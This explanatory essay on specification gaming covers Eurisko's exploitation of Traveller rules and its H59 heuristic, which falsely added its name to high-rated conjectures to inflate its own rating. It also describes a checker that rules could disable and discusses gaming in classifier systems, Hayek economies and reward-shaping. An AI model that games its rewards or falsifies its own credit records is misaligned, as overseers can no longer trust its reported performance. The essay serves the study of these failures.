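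Lenat thought Eurisko's lack of common-sense knowledge had helped it, because it had few preconceptions about what a good fleet should look like. The human players modeled their fleets on real navies, so they produced the sensible designs GDW had anticipated.

### New rules and a different fleet

GDW changed the rules for 1982. It banned the repair of damaged ships, which made the lifeboat almost worthless, and it outlawed the self-transporting fighters. It also slowed the exchange of places between front and rear. Lenat told Johnson that the final version came out only a week or so before the tournament, which would not have been enough time in the first year. Many of the specific designs were now illegal or useless, but most of the general heuristics still worked.

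Most ships in the 1982 fleet were very fast and had no armour, whereas most of the 1981 ships had been slow and heavily armoured. These fast ships still had no large weapons, even though the new rules made those much cheaper. Following the "nearly extreme" heuristic, Eurisko also designed a ship with great offensive power and practically no defence. Experienced players jeered at the fleet, as they had the year before. It reached the final, where the opponent saw the heavily armed ships and resigned without firing.

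The best-known story about this fleet is that its damaged ships sank themselves. *How David Beats Goliath* (Gladwell, 2009), a *New Yorker* article about underdogs, brought the story to a wide audience. In Gladwell's version, the new rules rewarded a fleet's agility, and Lenat explains that any damaged ship "would sink itself" to raise the fleet's agility again. This makes sense if the least agile ship set the fleet's agility. If every ship has an agility of 6 and damage reduces one to 2, the fleet's agility drops to 2 until that ship is gone.

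*EURISKO* describes the 1982 fleet but does not mention any of this. The source is a single sentence in the companion paper, where Lenat writes that the new rules created more loopholes than they removed, and that one of these involved a ship which, when damaged, fired on itself and sank so as not to reduce the fleet's agility. He does not say that any ship did this at the tournament, or that the tactic helped win it. The journal received the paper in August 1982, weeks after the tournament, so the story dates from that time, but Gladwell's article gives the tactic more importance than Lenat did.

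The same article seems to have merged the two fleets. It describes the 1981 fleet as a huge number of small ships with "absolutely no defense and no mobility", and later as a thousand ships. The low mobility fits 1981, but the lack of defence fits 1982, and the 1981 fleet had only 96 ships. Gladwell also writes that Lenat gave Eurisko no advice, which is hard to reconcile with the starting fleet and the morning reviews. He says the program ran for ten hours a night on a hundred computers for about a month, or some 30,000 machine-hours, but Lenat reported 1,300 for both years together. Much of this comes from Lenat's recollections nearly three decades later, so the papers from the time are more reliable.

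Lenat did not return in 1983. *EURISKO*, which he revised in October 1982, discusses the upcoming tournament and its new rules, including a ban on drop tanks. By 1984 he was telling Johnson that the organisers had threatened to end the tournaments if he entered and won again.

### Gaming or good play?

Lenat called Eurisko's finds "unrealistic loopholes" and thought few of them applied to real naval design. This did not bother him, because his goal was "to win the tournament, not break new ground in real warfare".

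Whether that counts as specification gaming depends on whose intention matters. Dantzig wrote the objective for his diet and had to eat the result himself, but here GDW wrote the rules and Lenat ran the program. GDW wanted the rules to represent combat between plausible fleets, and by that standard Eurisko found high-scoring designs that defeated the purpose. Lenat wanted to win under the rules as written, and Eurisko's designs did that, so his objective matched his intention.

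The designs also differ in how much they depend on the game's particular rules. A clever human admiral might choose a swarm of cheap, armoured ships, and the strategy would probably still be decent under somewhat more realistic rules. The crew of 101 is a hack, because its whole value comes from a rounding rule. The threat of endless repair lies in between. Retreating to make repairs is ordinary military practice, but doing it forever behind one ship the enemy cannot hit works only in a game with no other way to end the battle.

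Players who have since analysed the fleet make a similar distinction. In a forum discussion with Spinward Flow, one player argues that drop tanks were technically correct in the tournament, but that nobody would use them this way in a campaign, where the fleet has to survive after the battle. The same player thinks the organisers were right to ban them from tournaments but sees no need to ban them elsewhere. This treats the drop-tank designs as a reasonable response to a badly designed tournament.

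Gladwell sides with the program. In his telling, the organisers were insiders who objected because an outsider had ignored their conventions. They also had a more ordinary reason to object, since people who had travelled to San Mateo to play a war game could fairly feel that they had not played one. Most battles lasted between two and four hours, but most of Lenat's were over in minutes, often because the opponent calculated that they would lose and resigned.

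### What Traveller players dispute

Lenat wrote that the 1981 win made Eurisko the ranking player in the United States, and Johnson's article describes the event as the contest for national champion. *Note to Self* (2025), a hobbyist's review of the evidence, counts three national competitions that year, in California, New Jersey and Wisconsin. Each had a different winner, and there was no play-off. The reviewer thinks Lenat's fleet would have beaten the other two winners' conventional fleets.

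The evidence for the 1981 win is fairly strong. *EURISKO* cites a report on the tournament by Wiseman in the *Journal of the Travellers' Aid Society*. This was GDW's own magazine, edited by GDW co-founder Loren Wiseman, according to Designers & Dragons' *The Journal of the Travellers' Aid Society v1 Index*. The players' listing, which they trace to the magazine's tenth issue, matches Lenat's figures of 96 ships in total and 75 of the main type. The evidence for 1982 is thinner, and the hobbyist who wrote *Note to Self* could not find a listing of that fleet.

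The listing casts doubt on some details of Lenat's account. Lenat describes one small, purely defensive ship, but the listing has seven Wasps, each carrying missiles. Players also question whether the Wasps were unhittable. In the discussion with Spinward Flow, one points out that a few missile bays or a large particle accelerator would have dealt with them. The disagreement is partly about wording, since Lenat claimed only that no reasonable enemy ship could hit the lifeboat, and he brought particle accelerators himself to hit ships like it. By his account the finalist had no such weapon, so the threat of endless repair may have been sound against that fleet but a bluff against a better-prepared one.

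The crew trick is hard to find in the listing. The main ships have a crew of 131, and no other class is listed with 101, although the figure for one class is missing. If the 131 includes the 35 marines listed for each ship, 96 people would be left to run it. A hit that cut the crew to 100 might then do no harm, which would be the same trick with different numbers. Otherwise, the ships with 101 people may have belonged to the 1982 fleet or to a design that Lenat never entered.

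Lenat's account of the fuel tenders has a similar problem. Players in the thread with the listing quote entry requirements under which ships holding at least 10 per cent of the fleet's fuel must be able to refuel it. The quoted text doesn't require those ships to stay out of the fighting. If the quotation is complete, the rules allowed warships to serve as tenders, and using them that way took much less ingenuity than Lenat implies. The same requirements allow the fleet 200 pilots, whereas *Note to Self* gives 100. With one pilot per ship, an allowance of 100 would explain Lenat's limit of 100 ships. If the allowance was 200, a fleet of 96 may not have been close to the limit, and it would be a poor example of the "nearly extreme" heuristic.

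Some players doubt the story of the self-sinking ships. A participant in the forum thread *Cleon Class Battlerider* recalls that Lenat made the claim only years after the event, but the companion paper disproves this. The participant's stronger objection is that no known fleet listing shows the tactic and that apparently no battle reached the stage where anyone needed it.

It is also unclear how much of the 1981 win required Eurisko. Lenat reports that the runner-up had a similar but less extreme fleet. *Note to Self* describes that fleet as many fairly small, heavily armoured ships, without Lenat's specialist ships. The reviewer thinks it too would have beaten all the conventional fleets. If so, another entrant had worked out most of the winning strategy without Lenat's program.

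## How did a Eurisko rule take credit for other rules' discoveries?

Eurisko could exploit the rules of Traveller but not rewrite them, because GDW controlled them. It could, however, change the ratings of its own heuristics, and at least one heuristic reached a very high rating without doing any useful work.

Eurisko relied on ratings because most of the heuristics it produced were bad. In *The Nature of Heuristics*, Lenat describes a heuristic called H13, which looked for anything that was only occasionally useful and proposed making specialised versions of it. H13 was itself only occasionally useful, so Eurisko applied it to itself and produced 298 new heuristics. By Lenat's count, two were potential improvements, four were equivalent to the original, 180 did the same thing in fewer situations, 107 would practically never apply, and five were harmful.

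To reduce the waste, Lenat restarted the program with the four new heuristics that Eurisko had rated highest. The second run took 75 tasks instead of 500 and produced only 39 versions of H13, again including two good ones. A highly rated heuristic could therefore enter the next run and affect everything the program did there.

### Ratings and signatures

Eurisko stored each concept or heuristic as a "unit", a record with named slots. Some units had two ratings, Worth and MyWorth. The energy gun's Worth measured how useful the weapon was on a ship, and it fell from 500 to 100. Its MyWorth measured how useful the record had been to the program, counting such things as wasted computing time and interesting analogies. MyWorth fell only to 400, after Eurisko had compared the gun with other weapons and learned little.

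The prefix "My" marked facts about the record itself. The energy gun's MyCreator slot contained "DLenat" because Lenat had typed in the record. A slot called Creator would have named the gun's inventor.

When a heuristic made a new unit, the unit's MyCreator slot held the heuristic's name. Johnson writes that all these slots named Lenat at first, and that heuristics' names filled more and more of them as the program ran. Lenat kept these records so that Eurisko could learn from them, for example by finding a pattern in everything a particular new heuristic had tried to make. The records also helped with credit assignment, the problem of deciding which of many earlier rules deserves credit for a later success. If a heuristic's name kept appearing on good concepts, the heuristic presumably deserved a higher Worth.

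Eurisko's heuristics routinely changed slots. When hardly anything passed a test, Generalize-rare-predicate reduced the test's Worth by 10 per cent, halved the Worth of any narrower versions, and raised the Worth of broader versions by 20 per cent. Another heuristic, H12, lowered the Worth of any mathematical operation or heuristic whose results had always been numerous and worthless. The function that wrote values into slots could record how well justified a value was, but Lenat describes no check on which heuristic wrote it.

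### H59

In *EURISKO*, Lenat describes H59 as one of the first heuristics the program synthesised. It quickly reached a Worth of 999, almost the maximum. Lenat and his colleagues were excited, but could not see what made it so good. After monitoring it carefully, they found that H59 added its own name to a conjecture's list of discoverers whenever a new one with a high Worth appeared.

Lenat had already told what looks like the same story in *The Nature of Heuristics*, without giving the heuristic a number. He looked at a new heuristic because its Worth kept rising, and found that it did "no real work at all". Just before the program assigned credit and blame, the heuristic went through all the new concepts and added its name to the ones with high Worth, so its name counted as much as if it had been there from the start.

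Lenat did not publish the formula that turned credit into Worth, so this example uses an invented one. Suppose three heuristics, A, B and H59, each start with a Worth of 500. For each conjecture that has its name on it, a heuristic gains 100 points if the conjecture is rated 700 or more and loses 50 if it is rated lower. A and B make three conjectures each.

| Conjecture | Its Worth | Found by | Names recorded | A | B | H59 |
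|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | | | | 500 | 500 | 500 |
| 1 | 800 | A | A, H59 | 600 | 500 | 600 |
| 2 | 300 | B | B | 600 | 450 | 600 |
| 3 | 750 | B | B, H59 | 600 | 550 | 700 |
| 4 | 200 | A | A | 550 | 550 | 700 |
| 5 | 900 | A | A, H59 | 650 | 550 | 800 |
| 6 | 850 | B | B, H59 | 650 | 650 | 900 |

H59 finishes 250 points ahead of A and B, the two heuristics that made all six conjectures. It adds its name to a conjecture only after checking the conjecture's rating, so it gets credit for both heuristics' successes and no blame for their failures. Without H59, A and B would have made the same conjectures and ended with the same ratings. The scoring formula works correctly on every line, but it uses a false list of names.

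Lenat remarked that nothing was "wrong" with the policy except that it failed to lead to better results in the long run. H59 could also have taken computing time from heuristics that did something, because Eurisko preferred to run heuristics with a higher Worth, other things being equal. Another heuristic recommended generalising any operator that had often succeeded, which might have led Eurisko to create similar rules from H59. Lenat does not report that either happened.

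Eurisko could catch some bad heuristics without help. One faulty variant of H13 kept creating tasks, and the tasks kept creating concepts, until another heuristic responded to the sudden influx of unexamined concepts. Eurisko deleted the variant and wrote new rules that would have prevented it. H59 caused no such influx, and its rating did not prompt the program to investigate it. People found it because they wanted to know why it was so successful.

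H59 most resembles the child in the library story who typed in a total of 900, since both bypassed the task and interfered with the scoring. H59 raised its score indirectly, by falsifying the records that the program's ordinary credit assignment relied on. This didn't require any intention to cheat. Lenat doesn't explain how H59 arose, but recording a creator's name was a routine operation, so a small change to a legitimate rule could have produced it. Its high rating would then have kept it in use.

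### Why the safeguard had to be out of reach

Lenat explains that the rules had full access to Eurisko's code, and therefore to any safeguard he might put there. He could have added a heuristic that compared each list of discoverers with the program's history and removed any name that didn't belong. But that checker would have been another unit, so other heuristics could have lowered its Worth until it rarely ran, changed its conditions so that it never applied, or deleted it. A second checker to guard the first would have had the same weakness.

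In practice, a checker might have survived for a long time, because Eurisko made some of its changes at random and might not have altered it. But a heuristic that happened to disable the checker could have kept its false credit, which would have raised its Worth rating.

Banning H59 alone would not have helped much either. Lenat calls its trick a "generic type of finessing" of the evaluation mechanism, and a heuristic could also have erased its rivals' names from good conjectures or written 999 directly into its own Worth slot.

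Lenat and his colleagues eventually created a small "meta-level" of code that the rest of the system could not modify. Checks in that code did not need further checks to guard them, because a heuristic could no longer disable them to raise its own rating.

The repair went somewhat against Eurisko's design. Lenat had built the program on the hypothesis that rules about rules needed no separate category. Eurisko later defined that category anyway, and kept it because such rules took much longer to run on other rules. Lenat had also stored the control procedure as editable units so that Eurisko could improve it. He probably lost little by protecting some of the code, since the program's attempts to modify its control code had always led to bugs.

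Lenat describes the repair in one sentence and does not list what the meta-level contained. If it held only the procedure for assigning credit, H59 could have continued, because it had never altered that procedure. To stop it, the protected code would also have had to control the lists of discoverers, either by writing them itself or by checking each new name against a history that heuristics couldn't edit.

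The Worth slots were harder to protect. Lenat could not lock them because heuristics such as H12 had to change them to do their jobs. Any protected check on those changes would have had to distinguish deserved changes from undeserved ones, which was much of the purpose of the ratings themselves. Protection also doesn't prevent a worthless conjecture from earning a high rating without any tampering. Lenat doesn't report whether similar tricks appeared later.

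### Two accidents that were not gaming

Right after H59, Lenat describes a "bug" he considered even stranger. During what he calls a "daring but ill-advised experiment", Eurisko produced a heuristic for eliminating all machine-made heuristics on the grounds that they were terrible. This heuristic was itself machine-made and happened to be one of the first that Eurisko eliminated. The generalisation was not completely unreasonable, since few of H13's 298 offspring were any good.

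In a 1984 retelling of Lenat's story, quoted on Ralph Kenyon's website, Eurisko found that human rules tended to be better than its own, and the first machine-made rule it erased was the one against machine-made rules. Lenat wrote only that this rule was one of the first to be erased.

The self-deleting heuristic was too broad and happened to apply to itself. This was not gaming, because the heuristic gained nothing from it. If Eurisko had reached that heuristic last, the program could have lost every heuristic it had ever made. That would have been a disaster for Lenat, but still not gaming, because the losses would not have improved any score.

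The other accident came from a project in which Lenat gave Eurisko units describing functions of Lisp, the programming language he had written it in. Lisp's EQUAL function checks whether two structures have the same contents, while EQ checks only whether they are the same object in memory, which is faster. Eurisko collected examples of both and correctly conjectured that EQ was a special case of EQUAL. It then tried running EQ first as a shortcut, which made EQUAL faster and exposed a small flaw in that version of Lisp.

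Eurisko had a general heuristic for replacing any function with a faster one that could often do the same job, so it began substituting EQ for EQUAL in its own code. This occasionally helped, but most of the substitutions introduced bugs, because two separate copies of a list are EQUAL but not EQ.

Eurisko arrived at the concept of an atom, the basic indivisible item in Lisp, by analysing the difference between the two tests. It then began overwriting the part of an atom that programmers reach with the function CDR. CDR gives everything after the first element of a list, but in an atom the same location could hold information that the Lisp system needed, so overwriting it damaged the environment Eurisko ran in. Lenat joked about the parallel with humankind's discovery of atoms, and found the damage hard to prevent once the program had the concept.

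Overwriting atoms was an accident. Lenat does not report that any rating rewarded it, and a program that wrecks its own environment can't keep earning credit. Replacing EQUAL with EQ is closer to gaming, since the heuristic behind it favoured faster code and required only that the replacement "often" be right. Faster but wrong code could meet that standard while defeating its purpose. But such bugs tend to cause visible errors, whereas H59 produced only a good rating. Eurisko later defined a class of functions that were fast but dangerous, which Lenat thought was a useful concept for Lisp programmers.

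### How reliable is the record?

The evidence for H59 consists of a short paragraph in *EURISKO*, a few sentences in *The Nature of Heuristics*, and a passage in Johnson's article. All of it comes from Lenat. He printed the energy gun's record and some of the slots of Generalize-rare-predicate, but no part of H59's record. The sources include no execution trace, no date, and no list of the conjectures that H59 added its name to.

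The three accounts agree on the main point but differ in detail. H59 puts its name on conjectures in one of Lenat's versions and on concepts in the other. Only Johnson specifies that it wrote its name in the MyCreator slots. The records that Lenat printed have a single name in that slot, but he describes H59 as becoming one of several discoverers, so it may have used a different slot. Most later retellings follow the 1983 version, which includes the memorable figure of 999.

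The heuristic's number is weak evidence that Eurisko made it. Lenat and two colleagues supplied about fifty heuristics for the program's first subject, mathematics, and Lenat's team later added H61, H62 and H63 by hand for Traveller. If they numbered heuristics in order, 59 is about right for one of the first that Eurisko made itself.

Other researchers had broader doubts about Lenat's results, mostly about AM, the mathematical discovery program he wrote for his 1976 doctorate. AM started from set theory and reached arithmetic and prime numbers. According to Johnson, the share of good concepts then fell from 62.5 per cent to less than 10 per cent. In *AM: A Case Study in AI Methodology* (1984), Graeme Ritchie and Keith Hanna argued that the program's performance was impressive but its techniques were obscure, which made the program a poor basis for further research.

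According to Paraprogramming Dispatches' *Some documents on AM and EURISKO*, critics misunderstood parts of AM because Lenat had described it in informal pseudocode. He and John Seely Brown replied in *Why AM and Eurisko Appear to Work*, which traces AM's main limitation to its inability to discover powerful new heuristics for the fields it opened up.

Lenat had already conceded in *EURISKO* that AM's success looked like something of a fluke. AM made new concepts by altering short pieces of Lisp code, and many important mathematical ideas happen to be short when written in Lisp. The same alterations almost always ruined heuristics, whose code could be more than a page long, until Lenat divided it into many small slots. He also listed criteria for subjects that suit automated discovery, but admitted that using them to explain AM and Eurisko was circular because he had derived them from those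 programs.

Ken Haase of MIT tested Lenat's ideas by partially reimplementing AM and Eurisko before designing his own program, Cyrano (Haase 1987, *Discovery Systems*). He was particularly interested in how AM had got from sets to numbers. AM had a test for whether two lists were the same size, and a heuristic called CANONIZE looked for a standard form that all lists of one size would share. It replaced every element with the symbol T, so any list of three things became (T T T). Lenat named these lists of Ts "Numbers".

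Haase objected that AM had only produced a special kind of list, and that the connection to number came from the name Lenat gave it. He also found that CANONIZE recognised only a few fixed ways of changing a list and could do nothing with the structureless objects it produced. AM therefore used CANONIZE only once, which Haase thought contributed to the program's stalling.

The critics disagreed about how well Lenat had followed up his own work. Dietterich, a computer scientist at Oregon State University, called AM a success because of its novel behaviour but a "methodological failure" because nobody had studied why it succeeded and failed. Haase was kinder, and considered Lenat's attempts to explain AM's problems unusual in a field that tended to drop a program after brief fame.

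These doubts apply less to H59 than to Eurisko's discoveries. Counting (T T T) as the number three takes interpretation, much of which Lenat supplied, but a programmer could easily have seen in the code that a rule had added its name to a list. The architecture, as described, would have allowed this. The story also reflects poorly on the program's ratings, although Lenat clearly enjoyed it as a curiosity. It is probably true in outline, but we have only Lenat's word for the 999, the speed of the rise and the exact slot.

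H59 is a reason for caution about Lenat's other figures. He reports that in about 500 hours of mathematics, Eurisko considered a thousand new concepts and rated 200 of them interesting. The program initially made this judgement itself, and H59 had shown that its ratings could be badly wrong. Lenat writes that people later inspected the results and confirmed them, so the figure depends heavily on how carefully he and his colleagues did this.

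### The recovered program

For four decades nobody outside Lenat's circle could check any of this against the code. Lenat kept Eurisko's source private, and when people asked in later years he said he had no copy. *Doug Lenat's source code for AM and EURISKO*, by the programmer White_Flame, describes how it was recovered. In November 2023 White_Flame was rereading a passage in Lenat's thesis that named AM's files and listed the ones to take for readers who wanted "to steal AM". A search for those names led to SAILDART, an archive of files from Stanford's AI laboratory. Lenat's directory there contained AM, Eurisko and files related to Traveller. It had been password-protected until his death earlier that year.

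A user called seveno4 got Lenat's Eurisko running in 2024 with almost no changes, using Medley Interlisp, a revived version of the Lisp environment that Xerox developed. The port's short instructions are to compile one file, load it, and start Eurisko with an optional number from 0 to 100 that controls how much it prints. According to a post in *Eurisko lives*, a thread on a Traveller forum, the people working on the code have promised to release the war-game material later.

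Nobody appears to have published a reproduction of H59. Rerunning the program may not produce the rule, because Eurisko made some choices at random, Lenat intervened every morning, and the surviving files may come from a different stage of its development. A more direct test would be to write H59 by hand, add it to the program and watch the rule's Worth. If its Worth rose, that would confirm the mechanism, though not that Eurisko invented the rule. If the program blocked it, the code responsible might show what Lenat had put in the protected meta-level.

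## How did other rule-learning systems deal with unearned credit?

H59 got its rating from a list of names that any heuristic could edit. John Holland, who also invented the genetic algorithm, had been developing a different kind of rule-learning program, the classifier system, since the 1970s. Its rules could only post messages, so they could not alter a rating or a record, and each rule had to give up part of its own rating for a chance to act. Rules still gained unearned credit in two ways that required no tampering.

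### Rules that pay to act

Bull, in *Learning Classifier Systems*, describes the standard version. The input is a string of binary digits. Each rule has a condition and an action written with 0, 1 and #, where # in a condition matches either digit, so 1#1 matches both 111 and 101. Several rules usually match, and they compete by bidding:

bid = β × specificity × strength

Strength is the rule's accumulated earnings, specificity is the share of the rule that isn't #, and β is a constant well below 1. One winner's action becomes the system's output. Other winners may post messages to a short internal list, and rules can respond to those messages at the next step. The system collects the winners' bids in a "bucket" and divides them equally among the winners of the previous step. Any reward from outside goes to the rule that produced the last output. Holland called this procedure the bucket brigade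 and compared each rule to a middleman in a chain of trade.

Suppose rules A, B and C act in that order to complete a task, and the system then receives a reward of 100. Each rule starts with a strength of 100 and bids a tenth of it. On the first run, C gives 10 to B and B gives 10 to A. A also gives up 10, but no rule receives it because A acted first. Only C gains strength, because the reward goes to the last rule to act.

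| | A | B | C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 100 | 100 | 100 |
| After run 1 | 100 | 100 | 190 |
| After run 2 | 100 | 109 | 271 |
| After run 3 | 100.9 | 125.2 | 343.9 |
| Eventually | 1,000 | 1,000 | 1,000 |

C's higher strength makes it bid more, which raises B's strength and later A's. Each rule's strength stops changing when its bid equals its income, which here happens at a bid of 100 for all three. A ends up with as much credit as C although it never receives the reward directly. However, the process is slow, since A gains nothing until the third run. *Credit Assignment in Rule Discovery Systems Based on Genetic Algorithms* (Grefenstette, 1988) addresses the case in which long sequences of rules fire before any reward arrives.

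Suppose a new rule U posts a message alongside B. No other rule responds to U's message, so U has no effect. But U was a winner at the step before C acted, so it gets half of the strength C passes back. B and U each receive 50 and settle at a strength of 500. A and C are unaffected, because B and U together still pass 100 back to A.

B now bids 50 instead of 100. If a rival rule could end the task at B's step for a reward of 60, it would bid up to 60 and the system would choose it more often than B, even though B leads to a reward of 100. The genetic algorithm makes this worse by picking strong rules as parents. With four rules like U active beside B, B would get only 20.

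Unlike with H59, every record about U is true. U was active when the payment came, and the bucket brigade treats being active as a sign of having helped. Baum and Durdanovic (2000), in *Evolution of Cooperative Problem Solving in an Artificial Economy*, call the result a tragedy of the commons. They say active rules usually share the outside reward too. When they do, a rule could profit from being active at the right moment even if its action did harm.

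Classifier systems did work on some problems. Bull reports that in 1983 David Goldberg trained one with 60 rules to control a simulated gas pipeline, which took about 1,000 simulated days. But according to Baum and Durdanovic, classifier systems rarely achieved stable chains of more than a few rules. Stewart Wilson simplified the design in 1994. In his version, ZCS, a rule shared in a payment only if it had recommended the action the system took, so U would no longer have been paid for an irrelevant message. Matching rules that had recommended a different action paid a tax.

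### Overgeneral rules

The other kind of unearned credit comes from the # symbol. Suppose a system sees two inputs, 10 and 11, equally often, and must go left or right.

| Input | Reward for left | Reward for right |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 1,000 | 0 |
| 11 | 0 | 100 |

A broad rule, "go left on 1#", is correct for 10 and wrong for 11. A narrow rule, "go right on 11", is always correct and earns 100 every time it acts. The broad rule earns 1,000 or nothing, so it averages around 500 and outbids the narrow rule on 11, where the broad rule is wrong.

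Holland's formula gives the narrow rule extra weight for being specific, but this doesn't help in the long run. A rule that bids a smaller fraction of its strength keeps more of its earnings, so its strength grows until its bid again equals its average income. If the system picks rules with probability proportional to their bids, the broad rule settles at a bid of about 540 and wins 84 per cent of the time on input 11. The system then collects about 16 of the 100 points available there.

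A better rule for 10 would not solve this, because the broad rule would keep some of its income. Suppose the genetic algorithm produces a rule that goes left on 10 only and bids 1,000. The broad rule still wins some of the time on 10, and its bid falls only to 200, which is enough to beat the narrow rule on 11 two times out of three.

Kovacs, in *Towards a Theory of Strong Overgeneral Classifiers*, calls such rules the "Achilles' heel" of traditional classifier systems and shows that they depend on the reward function. In the example, the problem arises from the difference between the rewards of 1,000 and 100. If going right on 11 also earned 1,000, the narrow rule would bid 1,000 and the original broad rule only about 700. The reward function describes the task correctly, since the correct action earns more on both inputs. The fault is in summarising a rule by its average reward, which lets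 success on one input offset failure on another.

Wilson's 1995 system, XCS, stopped using income as fitness. Each rule has a prediction p of the payoff it will receive, an estimate ε of its typical error, and a fitness based on how small that error is. Bull gives the updates. When a payoff P arrives,

ε ← ε + β(|P − p| − ε)
p ← p + β(P − p)

and the rule's accuracy is 1 if ε is below a tolerance ε₀, and α(ε₀/ε)^ν otherwise. Its fitness then moves towards its share of the total accuracy among the rules that recommended the same action on that occasion.

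The broad rule receives 1,000 on one input and 0 on the other, so its prediction hovers around 500 and is always wrong by about 500. With ε₀ = 10, α = 0.1 and ν = 2 (values chosen for illustration), its accuracy is 0.00004. Mutation can replace its # with a 0 in one copy and a 1 in another. The first copy goes left on 10 and correctly predicts 1,000, while the second goes left on 11 and correctly predicts 0. Both have an accuracy of 1, so they leave almost no fitness for the broad rule.

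XCS estimates the value of an action by averaging the predictions of the rules that recommend it, weighted by fitness. On 11, the estimate is now close to 0 for going left and 100 for going right, so the system goes right. This works only because XCS keeps the second copy, a rule that always earns nothing and that a system based on strength would have discarded. XCS is designed to build a complete map of what each action leads to, including the bad ones, and while learning it usually picks a random action about half the time to collect the data for this map.

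*Rule Fitness and Pathology in Learning Classifier Systems* attributes XCS's better adaptation and generalisation to how it handles such rules. The analysis is qualitative because it uses an extremely simplified classifier system. Consistent with this attribution, Bull reports that ZCS's results were good but not optimal when Wilson introduced it, and that XCS had largely replaced it by the time Bull wrote.

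### Eurisko as an ecosystem

Mark Miller of Xerox and Eric Drexler of MIT thought that Eurisko's problem was economic. Their *Comparative Ecology* (1988) treats Eurisko's heuristics as organisms that compete for computing time, and describes the self-crediting heuristic as a parasite because it consumes resources and returns nothing of value. They look for the strategy in each ecosystem that no other strategy can displace once it is common, and conclude that it is "teeth and armor" for living things and self-reward for Eurisko.

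Miller and Drexler's explanation is that a heuristic could raise a rating without any heuristic giving something up. Ratings were claims on computing time, so heuristics could create such claims out of nothing. Banning self-reward would not have been enough, because two heuristics could have raised each other's ratings. A heuristic could also have given what Miller and Drexler call a "kickback" to a judge that already rated it highly. This would give the judge more influence over the program, even if the judge's ratings stayed the same.

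Miller and Drexler objected that Lenat's protected meta-level could stop all this only by freezing everything that assigned ratings, which gave up much of the flexibility he had wanted. They proposed a currency that heuristics could pass around but not create. Suppose two useless heuristics start with 500 units each, and on every turn each pays the other 100 for its services and 5 for computing time. The payments of 100 cancel out, but the computing charges bankrupt both heuristics after 100 turns. A larger ring would go broke the same way, so the program could defeat a conspiracy without recognising it. Creators would earn royalties on useful heuristics, divided by prior agreement, so H59 would have had no claim to them.

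Miller and Drexler did not build this version of Eurisko, and they presented many of their points as hypotheses to test. They also conceded that a productive heuristic might support a useless one by mistake for a while, and that fraud would remain possible. The system can have a built-in rule against stealing, but a rule against fraud would require it to understand every promise one program makes to another.

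### Baum's Hayek machines

Eric Baum of the NEC Research Institute built such an economy and named it Hayek. His 1996 paper, *Toward a Model of Mind as a Laissez-Faire Economy of Idiots*, introduced the first version, and his 2000 paper with Igor Durdanovic tested a later one, Hayek3.

Hayek is a population of small programs, called agents, each with some money. At any time one agent owns the whole world, and only that agent may act and collect rewards. Every agent predicts the result of its own actions and bids what it estimates that result is worth, up to the money it has. The highest bidder pays the current owner, acts, and keeps any reward plus the price that the next buyer pays. The owner can keep the world by outbidding the others, which costs it nothing because it pays itself. Agents also pay a tiny tax on computation, and the system removes any agent whose money falls below the amount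 it started with.

Suppose three agents win in turn with bids of 60, 80 and 95, and the third earns a reward of 100. Their profits are 20, 15 and 5, which add up to 40, the reward minus the first bid. A useless agent like U would have to bid more than 80, say 81, to take the world from the first agent. It does nothing, and the second agent then buys the world for 80, as before. The useless agent loses 1 plus tax, and no other agent is worse off. Baum and Durdanovic argue that if agents accept only profitable trades, a new agent can make money only by increasing what the whole system earns from the world. Irrational agents lose money and disappear.

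In the main test, Hayek3 had to copy a stack of coloured blocks using three other stacks, one of which would hold the copy, and then declare that it was done. It earned a reward only if the whole copy was correct. Given a built-in function that counted correct blocks, Hayek3 learned to copy 100-block stacks practically every time, and its best run solved almost 90 per cent of 200-block problems. Hundreds of agents acted in sequence, some clearing away wrong blocks, most adding right ones, and a few declaring the job finished. A neural network with the same function copied stacks of about eight blocks on an easier version of the task. Without the function, Hayek3 copied stacks of 20 to 50 blocks, depending on the set-up.

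It did less well on other puzzles. In the sliding-car game Rush Hour, it solved 15 of the 40 problems across all its runs and at most nine in a single run, while genetic programming solved none.

Baum and Durdanovic also broke their own rules to see what would happen, for example by starting new agents with money from outside the system. More than once, a bug in the code broke the rules instead. When agents could get money without earning it from the world, they did, and cooperation on the blocks disappeared. The bugs are a good early example of specification gaming, although the paper doesn't explain what they were or give figures for them.

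Baum and Durdanovic do report figures for the experiment on property rights. The system chose each auction's winner at random, with probability proportional to its bid, as ZCS had done. It never got past six-block problems, even with the function that counted correct blocks. Baum and Durdanovic attribute this to the violation of property rights, because an owner could no longer be sure of keeping the world by outbidding others. That may be right, but random selection would also have let low bidders interrupt a long sequence and undo its progress, which could have ruined performance even if credit assignment was sound.

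*Economy of Minds* (2026) revives the approach for language models. It generalises Hayek to agents that share one model but have different prompts. These agents bid and accumulate wealth much as Hayek's do.

### The reward from outside

These designs dealt with credit inside the system, but none of them checked whether the outside reward was for the right thing. Miller and Drexler write that the funder's criteria "represent the problem being posed to the system", so if the criteria are careless, the market will select heuristics that satisfy them anyway. XCS has the same limitation. If a bug in a simulator reliably gives a reward of 1,000 for a useless action, a rule that predicts 1,000 for that action is perfectly accurate and gets high fitness.

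The Rubik's cube experiments are more informative about this than Hayek's success with blocks, where the reward was hard to fault because a copied stack either matches the original or doesn't. In some runs, Baum and Durdanovic gave Hayek a completely scrambled cube and rewarded partial progress, measured in several ways. When they rewarded the number of correctly coloured squares, Hayek learned to gain about 20 squares. When they rewarded solving the small cubes in a fixed order, it learned to solve about ten of them, or the first layer and a little more. It improved on whichever measure they rewarded, then stopped improving after a few days. A high score on either measure doesn't mean the cube is close to solved, because finishing it often requires breaking up parts that are already correct.

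The first Hayek machine could solve large block problems only if Baum also paid it for partial progress. If undoing that progress cost nothing, one agent could place a correct block and collect the payment, another could remove the block, and the first could place it again for another payment. Baum and Durdanovic do not report that this happened, but conserving money would not have prevented it, because each payment would have been new income from the world.

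## Why did the simulated cyclist ride in circles?

In 1998 Jette Randløv and Preben Alstrøm of the Niels Bohr Institute in Copenhagen described training a simulated cyclist to ride to a distant goal. In their first experiments they rewarded it for riding towards the goal but did not punish it for riding away. The cyclist rode in circles, because it earned a reward on the half of each lap that took it towards the goal and lost nothing on the way back. It was rewarded repeatedly for the same progress, as the agents in Baum's first Hayek machine might have been.

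They had a good reason for adding the reward. Without it, the cyclist would have had almost nothing to learn from.

### Learning from rare rewards

A reinforcement learning agent cannot distinguish better actions from worse ones if nearly everything it does earns zero reward. Suppose a robot gets a reward only after ten correct choices in a row, each between two options. Choosing at random, it will succeed about once in 1,024 attempts, or about once in a million if the task requires twenty choices. Until its first success, it gets no feedback that favors one option over the other.

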